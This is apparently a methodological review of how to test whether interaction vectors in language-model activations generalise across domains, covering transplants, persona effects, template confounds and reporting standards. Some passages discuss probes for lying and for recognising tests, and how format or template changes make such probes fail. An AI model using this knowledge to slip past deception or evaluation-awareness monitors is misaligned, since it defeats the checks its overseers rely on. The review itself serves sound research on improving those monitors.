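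After an early intervention, later layers can still collect the information from earlier tokens, so good accuracy alone would be weak evidence. Arora and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy when keeping only the mean. Before layer 17, keeping h_ABC gave no better accuracy than keeping the mean alone.

The three-way interaction seems to develop from the two-way one. Removing h_AB at layer 15 stopped h_ABC from rising at layer 18, and h_ABC's share of the energy stayed low. The same order of events appeared in seven models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, although the change was more gradual in the Gemma models.

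The two interactions in the last row of the table also depend mainly on the difference between their two months, yet the model answers just as well without them. Prompts that only list the months of three talks and ask for the second produce the same pattern, with little energy. So finding the same arrangement of vectors in two domains would not show that the model uses it in either.

### Transplants between domains

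In a transplant, Arora and colleagues subtracted h_AB from the activation for a prompt about months and added the h_AB from a prompt about hours with the same positions in the cycle. For example, a prompt about January and March received the h_AB for 1 o'clock and 3 o'clock. The two cycles must have the same length, so months pair with hours (twelve) and weekdays with notes (seven).

| Interaction | Moved directly | Moved after alignment |
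|---|---|---|
| Two-way (h_AB) | Generally restores part of the accuracy lost by removing it | Restores more |
| Three-way (h_ABC) | Helps between months and hours in the Llama models, but rarely elsewhere | Restores much more, to varying degrees |

A direct transplant involves no fitting to make the domains agree, so the result for h_AB is evidence of the same effect on the output in a new domain, and it makes a similar direction likely. However, the result was uneven in the Llama models, where moving the vector from hours to months raised accuracy above the unmodified model's, while moving it from months to hours reduced accuracy. The prompts about months and hours also share most of their wording, since both concern a scheduled event. Transfer between weekdays and notes is a harder test because the prompts about notes concern intervals on a musical scale.

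The three-way interaction probably transfers less well because it represents the answer. A difference of three steps can be the same for months and hours, but "September" and "9 o'clock" are different words, and the later layers have to produce the right one. Months and hours were the exception, which fits this explanation because September is also the ninth month. Arora and colleagues suggest that the domains use different subspaces for the same structure, which is compatible with this explanation.

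They fitted their alignment in three steps:

1. For each domain, find the few directions that capture the most energy of the interaction (11 for cycles of twelve, 6 for cycles of seven).
2. Express every interaction vector as coordinates along these directions.
3. Find the rotation, possibly with a reflection, that brings the coordinates of one domain closest to those of the other.

They fitted all of this on seven of the ten prompt versions in each domain and tested it on the other three. Each version contained every combination of months or hours, so the fit for the three-way interaction used 7 × 1,728, or 12,096, vectors from the target domain. The test prompts had new names, events and dates, but the target domain was not held out.

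The test is also easier to pass after alignment than it seems. Suppose h_ABC consists of twelve vectors, one per answer, all equally long and equally far apart. Any two such sets match perfectly after some rotation, because all the lengths and angles are the same. The alignment then maps each answer in one domain to an answer in the other, such as "9 o'clock" to "September", and it would work equally well for any two domains with twelve distinct answers, even if neither were cyclic.

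Leaving out some answers would be more informative. A researcher could fit the rotation on prompts whose answers fall between January and August and test it on the other four months. The vectors for the first eight months would determine where the other four go if all twelve lay on a circle, but not if they were all equally far apart. This test would still not hold out the target domain, because nothing in the prompts about hours determines which directions a model uses for months.

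### Personas and tasks

Xu's study of personas and tasks mostly concerns how interactions affect the model's output. It covers 12 combinations of four personas and three tasks (20 prompts including baselines), and 48 combinations of eight longer personas and six tasks (63 prompts including baselines). For each combination, Xu replaced one activation with the sum of the baseline, the persona's effect and the task's effect, which leaves out the interaction. Xu measured the resulting change in the model's next-token probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same and grows as they move apart.

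For the 12 combinations in Gemma-2-2B, with the replacement at the last token of the prompt, the median divergence was 0.0004 at layer 6, 0.033 at layer 10, 0.37 at layer 14 and 1.37 at layer 18. Two small Qwen models also had low values in their early and middle layers. Xu concludes that in these layers the persona and the task combine almost additively in their effect on the next few tokens.

Another explanation for low values is that the replaced activation contributes little to the output. Xu's own follow-up experiments make this plausible for the persona. Xu counted how many of 24 longer continuations contained a word typical of the persona, such as "scalability" for an engineer:

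| Condition | Continuations with a typical word |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 16 of 24 |
| Additive replacement at layer 14 | 14 of 24 |
| Persona's effect subtracted at layer 14 | 15 of 24 |
| No persona in the prompt | 1 of 24 |

Subtracting the persona's effect did no more damage than the additive replacement, so the 14 out of 24 result is little evidence for additivity. Xu also inserted the exact activation from a prompt with the persona into a prompt without it. This reduced the median divergence from the persona's usual output from 3.05 to only 2.64, while the additive version reduced it to 2.84. Xu infers that the persona affects the output mainly because the model keeps attending to its description in the prompt.

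In the replacement experiment, Xu predicts the activation for Warren Buffett writing a haiku from Buffett's own effect and the haiku's own effect, so neither the persona nor the task is held out. The 48 combinations repeat the experiment on new material, but Xu does not carry an interaction vector from one task to another.

Testing whether a persona's interaction transfers to a new task would also require changing the baselines. The interaction for Buffett and the haiku and the one for Buffett and a book recommendation share two activations, those for Buffett with the baseline task and for the baseline persona with the baseline task. The two interactions would therefore have a cosine of about 0.5 even if the activations deviated from additivity by unrelated random vectors of equal average size. Using different baseline tasks for training and testing would remove this overlap.

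### Formality and emotion

In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) looked for interactions in OpenLLaMA-3B with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Claflin added a component that corrects the autoencoder's errors using combinations of features, including products of pairs. Training the two together reduced the reconstruction error by 41%. In an earlier version that trained them separately, additive combinations made up 95.5% of the correction, so the products contributed little.

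Claflin then used a 2 × 2 design with texts that were formal or informal and emotional or neutral. Of 7,500 features extracted from the new component, feature 4022 varied most across the four cells (F = 26.72, p = 2.85 × 10⁻⁹). For a comparison of four groups, these values are consistent with 40 texts in total, so there were probably ten per cell.

Claflin set this feature to several fixed levels and recorded the logits of four sets of words, such as formal words with little emotion ("therefore") and casual words with a lot ("totally"). The effects on the four sets were not the sum of a formality effect and an emotion effect (F = 5.06, p = 0.027). This is modest evidence that one feature, which Claflin selected from thousands, has a non-additive effect on the output. The interaction is between properties of the output words, and the result does not show that formality and emotion have the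 same interaction vector in different subject areas. The design has no factor for subject area, so a feature that behaved this way only for some subjects could have produced the same result.

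## What passing or failing the test shows

Suppose all six held-out scores are positive and the sign-flip test gives its smallest possible p-value. To conclude that truth and negation interact in the same way in topics nobody has tested, a researcher needs four premises:

1. The tested topics resemble the topics that the claim covers.
2. No confound is common to all the tested topics.
3. Nobody used a held-out topic to choose any part of the procedure that scored it.
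4. The score measures the interaction and not a main effect.

### Do the tested topics resemble the rest?

Success on one kind of new material may be a poor guide to success on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on one of two datasets to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other datasets. After training on SNLI, OPT-30B got 86.0% right on MNLI but only 49.7% on PAWS, a set of adversarial pairs made by scrambling words, where guessing gives 50%.

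Boglioni and colleagues also tested the models repeatedly during fine-tuning. For each test set, they calculated how much better or worse a model did than expected from its score on familiar data, and correlated these differences between test sets. The correlation between SciTail (science exam questions) and RTE (general inference) was 0.75 in OPT-13B and −0.93 in OLMo2-7B, although both models had trained on MNLI. They found no overall trend across models or test sets, and recommend using several test sets.

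These correlations describe fluctuations during fine-tuning, so they don't measure how often a direction that passes on six topics would fail on a seventh. But they are a reason to vary more than the topic, because all six held-out topics test the same kind of change, a change of subject.

The other obvious thing to vary is the template. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied directions meant to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Noël put identical tasks into 36 pairs of framings, with one framing in each pair announcing an evaluation and the other suggesting ordinary use, and took the difference of means for each pair. Two directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37. A researcher who used one pair of framings and held out tasks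 would therefore see almost perfect agreement and miss that new framings turn the direction by about 68 degrees.

Truth probes have the same weakness. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compared probes trained on the same statements with and without instructions in the prompt. In early and middle layers, the directions from the two conditions had low cosine similarity, and for factual recall they were almost orthogonal.

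A researcher can address this by writing every topic in several templates and holding out a template along with each topic. For example, they could compute the direction from five topics in three templates, then score it on the sixth topic in a fourth template. The choice of topics is harder to defend. It would help to draw them at random from a published list of categories. Otherwise, the researcher should limit the claim to topics like the six.

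### Why a shared template passes

Leaving out a topic removes only what is peculiar to that topic. Suppose a script fills in the wrong answers and accidentally leaves a double space before each of them. The double space then occurs in the false affirmed sentences ("Bhopal is a city in Peru") and in the true negated ones ("Bhopal is not a city in Peru"), but in neither of the other cells. If it shifts the activation by a vector v, it contributes

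$$\frac{0 - v - v + 0}{4} = -\frac{v}{2}$$

to the interaction vector of every topic. Even if truth and negation do not interact at all, every held-out score is then half the length of v. Adding topics makes matters worse. With ten topics the p-value could fall to 0.002, but the evidence for the claim would be no better.

Something similar may explain the perfect transfer in *Rift*, where the deceptive prompts in all three domains followed one role-playing template. The AUROC was at least 0.965 at every layer, including the earliest ones, which probably don't represent deception yet but could easily register a different template. In a test that changed both the way of eliciting lies and the model family, the average AUROC was 0.821, compared with 0.933 when only the model family changed. This suggests that only part of the signal survives a change of format.

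*Rule vs. Consequence* shows how to check for such a confound. Its rule-based questions cite a norm ("Given the social rule that..."), and its consequence-based questions mostly ask about outcomes and effects. As mentioned earlier, a probe for this difference had an accuracy of at least 0.90 on three of the four held-out sources but failed on the fourth (0.517). The study compared a similar probe with classifiers that saw only words, first on ordinary test questions and then on 32 questions that the author wrote in new phrasings:

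| Classifier | Ordinary test questions | Newly phrased questions |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Word pairs | 1.000 | 0.438 |
| Activation probe | 1.000 | 0.594 |
| Hand-picked keywords | 0.879 | 0.750 |

A classifier that used only words scored perfectly on the ordinary questions, so a probe that detected only the templates would also do well on the three held-out sources. An accuracy of 0.594 is 19 correct out of 32, and guessing does at least that well 19% of the time. The author reports that the probe beat the stronger word classifier by 0.156, but that is its lead over the weaker one, which used word pairs. Its lead over the single-word classifier was 0.094, or three questions. The keyword list did better than the probe, presumably because the framing has to show in the wording somehow and some of the usual words survived the rewriting. The transfer between sources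 is therefore very weak evidence that the model represents moral framing, though these results don't show that it lacks such a representation. The study's 2 × 2 design of framing and verdict could also be used to test for an interaction.

For an interaction, the most direct check is to run the leave-one-domain-out test on word counts instead of activations. In the sentences about Bhopal, the interaction vector of the counts is +½ for "India", −½ for "Peru" and 0 for every other word. If the topics share no answer words, their vectors are at right angles and the held-out score is 0. Counting the double space as a word adds an entry of −½ to every topic's vector and raises the score to 0.42. A positive score on word counts therefore shows that the topics share a cue in their wording, but this check cannot detect a confound of meaning, such as whether the city and the country belong together.

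Another remedy is to cross the suspected confound with the property of interest. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this for a probe that distinguishes test questions from ordinary requests in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The usual training data contrast benchmark questions with casual chat, so purpose and format coincide. A probe trained on such data labelled 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests when they were rewritten in a benchmark format. When the training data contained both purposes in both formats, this error rate fell to 7.2%.

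That improvement is weaker evidence than the original failure, because the second probe was trained and tested on the same four collections, and a language model had rewritten one of them. The probe may have learned to recognise the collections, which is another reason to hold out at least one format or source completely.

### Choices that involve the held-out topic

The usual objection is that researchers pick the layer with the best result, which introduces a bias that varies widely in size. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of networks for brain recordings, choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in one case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer seemed to beat the network's output, but only when the test data influenced the choice of layer. *Character Information in Language Models*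 (2026) reports a bias of only 0.001 to 0.019 for language-model probes when the best of 12 layers is chosen on the test words.

Neither study tests interactions. The bias was small in the second study, but it grows with the noise in the scores, so it could be larger for topics with eight sentences each.

Choosing the layer using only the training topics removes this bias. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* does this with cross-validation on the training data. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) instead reserves an entire domain for choosing settings, which in our case would mean four topics for fitting, one for choosing the layer and one for testing. If the test data must influence the settings, *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends testing on several domains at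 once, because one setting is less likely to suit all of them by chance. This reduces the bias but does not remove it.

No selection procedure can prevent every leak. A researcher who sees a poor score for cities may decide that the sentences about Bhopal were badly written, replace them and run the test again. The new sentences may be better, but cities are no longer a held-out topic. The best solution is to finalize the direction and the scoring rule before writing sentences for a seventh topic.

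### Is it really a score for the interaction?

A truth probe's accuracy in a new topic is evidence about the main effect of truth, not an interaction. Even an XOR probe can reach 75% accuracy when there is no interaction. The held-out score avoids both problems because the main effects cancel in I(d).

If a study reports an accuracy or AUROC instead, researchers can check whether that score measures the interaction by removing the interaction from the held-out topic. They subtract I(d) from each activation in the two XOR cells and add it to each activation in the other two, which makes the cell averages exactly additive and changes nothing else. If the score stays almost as high as before, it wasn't measuring the interaction.

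Even a measure that passes this check cannot rule out the matching-pair explanation, which takes sentences of another kind, such as negated number comparisons.

### What a failure can mean

A mean held-out score near zero is often taken to show that the topics share no interaction. There are at least four other explanations:

| Explanation | Follow-up | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
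| No shared interaction | Compare agreement between wordings of one topic with agreement between topics | Wordings agree, topics do not, and the other explanations fail |
| Too little data | Add an artificial interaction of known length to every topic | The test misses it |
| A shared interaction hidden by topic-specific ones | Add training topics | Held-out scores rise |
| The same structure in rotated coordinates | Fit a rotation on other properties and apply it to the interaction | The rotated vector predicts the new topic |
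| An unsuitable layer | Choose the layer by transfer among the training topics | The held-out topic then passes |

With 48 sentences, the test could easily fail because of **too little data**. Suppose every topic has the same interaction vector, of length 1, with a noise variance of 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions. Along the true direction, the XOR sentences would be two standard deviations above the others on average, giving an AUROC of about 0.92 if the main effects are at right angles to it. But the test has to estimate that direction from noisy data, so the expected held-out score is only about 0.1. The mean of six scores varies by about 0.2 through noise alone, so the test would usually miss this interaction.

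Adding an artificial interaction shows what the test can detect. The researcher picks a random vector, adds it to every activation in the XOR cells, subtracts it from the others, and reruns the test. Repeating this with longer vectors gives the smallest interaction the test reliably detects. Failing the test is evidence only against interactions at least that large.

Comparing wordings within a topic needs a lot of data too. With one wording in each half, the average split-half dot product over six topics has a standard deviation of about 6.5 when there is no interaction. Each topic's interaction vector therefore needs a length of about 3.6 for the average to be two standard deviations above zero. If the interaction estimates from a small dataset agree neither across wordings nor across topics, the result is inconclusive.

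Researchers disagree about whether there is **a hidden shared interaction** behind truth directions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that truth probes generally transferred poorly between tasks, although three collections of factual questions transferred to one another. Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5. The paper describes these pairs as nearly orthogonal and concludes that there is no universal geometry of truth. Ying and colleagues reply that a general direction can exist even if probes trained on single domains fail to find it.

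A simple calculation supports the logic of this reply. Suppose the shared part of each interaction has length 1, and the topic-specific parts have length 3 and are at right angles to each other. The interactions of two topics then have a cosine of 0.1. Ignoring noise, the held-out score is 0.32 for a direction from one topic, 0.60 for five topics, and 0.82 for nineteen. Poor transfer between pairs of topics is therefore compatible with a shared interaction. Ying and colleagues' evidence, a probe trained on all domains together, does not establish a shared interaction, because such a probe can succeed without any shared direction. Testing on a new topic while increasing the number of training topics would provide better evidence.

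Low cosines can also be misleading. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so directions with a cosine of 0.4 are far from orthogonal. Ying and colleagues also note that activations hardly vary along most dimensions, and two probes can differ greatly in those dimensions and still classify everything the same way. They therefore weight the cosine by the covariance of the test data, which amounts to correlating the two probes' scores on the test sentences. This measure predicted transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine).

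**Rotated coordinates** would mean that two topics have the same arrangement of vectors in different parts of activation space. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) separates arrangement from location in a model of bilingual training. Shared structure in the two languages was enough to produce similar distances between representations. A probe trained on one language worked on the other only if the training data also linked the languages, for example by mixing them within a text.

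The standard way to look for a rotation is orthogonal Procrustes analysis. As *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) explains, it takes paired vectors, puts them in the rows of X and Y, and finds the orthogonal matrix R that minimises

$$\lVert XR - Y \rVert_F,$$

the square root of the summed squared differences between XR and Y. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) applied this to separately trained models of different languages. After the rotation, a sentence's representation in one model could usually be matched to its translation in the other.

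Because each topic has only one interaction vector, the researcher would have to fit R on other properties that both topics have, such as tense or number, and then check whether R maps the cities interaction vector onto the animals one. This takes many properties, because fifty pairs of vectors determine R in at most 50 dimensions, and the interaction may lie mostly outside them. Even a successful mapping would support a weaker claim than passing the test, because the interaction's direction would still differ between topics.

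**An unsuitable layer** can cause a failure even if the researcher chose it without looking at the test data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), the general validation procedure picked layers 4 and 5 for two of the probes on a 70-billion-parameter model, and those probes gave weak or near-chance results on most evaluations. A researcher who tries other layers after a failure needs to confirm any success on a topic that wasn't used in the search.

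### Readable does not mean used

A direction can pass every test above without affecting what the model does. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied a single property, whether a gain or loss is still on paper or has been realised. People tend to take more risks after a paper loss than after a realised one. Walsh and Barkett calculated a difference-of-means direction from 756 pairs of prompts at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B, then applied it to new prompts from the same domains, written by another model. The realised version scored higher in 26 of 28 pairs, and in 9 of 12 pairs that asked for a risky choice. Guessing would get at least 9 of 12 right about 7% of the time.

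They then added the direction to the model's activations while it chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 francs. The median change in the wager was zero at every strength. The average wager rose by about 12 francs when they pushed towards "paper" and by 7 to 15 francs when they pushed towards "realised", so reversing the direction did not reverse the effect.

The failure of steering to change wagers is good evidence that a readable direction need not give control over behaviour, but weaker evidence that the model ignores the property. When Walsh and Barkett asked the model to label each scenario as paper or realised, a similar intervention raised the share of "realised" labels only from 14.0% to 19.8%. If steering barely changes a direct judgement about the property, wagers may have stayed the same because the intervention was ineffective. They argue that even a weak intervention should have had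 the opposite effect when its sign was reversed, but if the effect was too small to measure, its reversal would be too. They also steered at only one layer and one token position.

Successful steering shows that a direction can influence a model's output, but not that the model relies on it. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, adding the framing direction moved the model's verdicts about 2.3 times as much as adding a random direction, but removing the framing direction had almost no selective effect, so the model does not seem to need it.

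A researcher could test whether a model uses a shared interaction by estimating its direction in five domains and removing the interaction along that direction in the sixth, leaving the main effects alone. If this changes the model's answers more than an equally large random change does, the interaction affects the output in the held-out domain. Transplanting an interaction from one domain to another, as Arora and colleagues did, tests the same thing.

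### What to report

Details that look minor can change the result. Noël tried 12 ways of carrying out a published method, all consistent with its description, which differed in matters such as which tokens to average over. These differences accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the scores, far more than the differences between the models being compared. A report of a leave-one-domain-out test for an interaction should therefore state:

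- the claim, the range of domains it covers, and how the researcher chose and separated the tested domains
- every sentence, with the numbers of facts, wordings and templates per domain, and anything that all the domains share
- the model, layer, token position and scaling, and which domains influenced each choice
- the exact formula for the score, and whether it uses all four cells of the held-out domain
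- the held-out score of every domain, with its sign, and a mean that includes the failures (*Rule vs. Consequence* gives a mean of 0.967 without its failed source, but the mean of all four is 0.854)
- the sizes of the main effects and of the interaction within each domain, corrected for noise
- the result of the same test on word counts, and on any template left out of training
- the p-value from flipping whole domains, with the smallest value that the number of domains allows
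- the smallest artificial interaction that the test could detect
- any results that used the held-out domain to choose settings, labelled as such
- the effect of removing or transplanting the interaction in a held-out domain, or a statement that nobody has tested whether the model uses it
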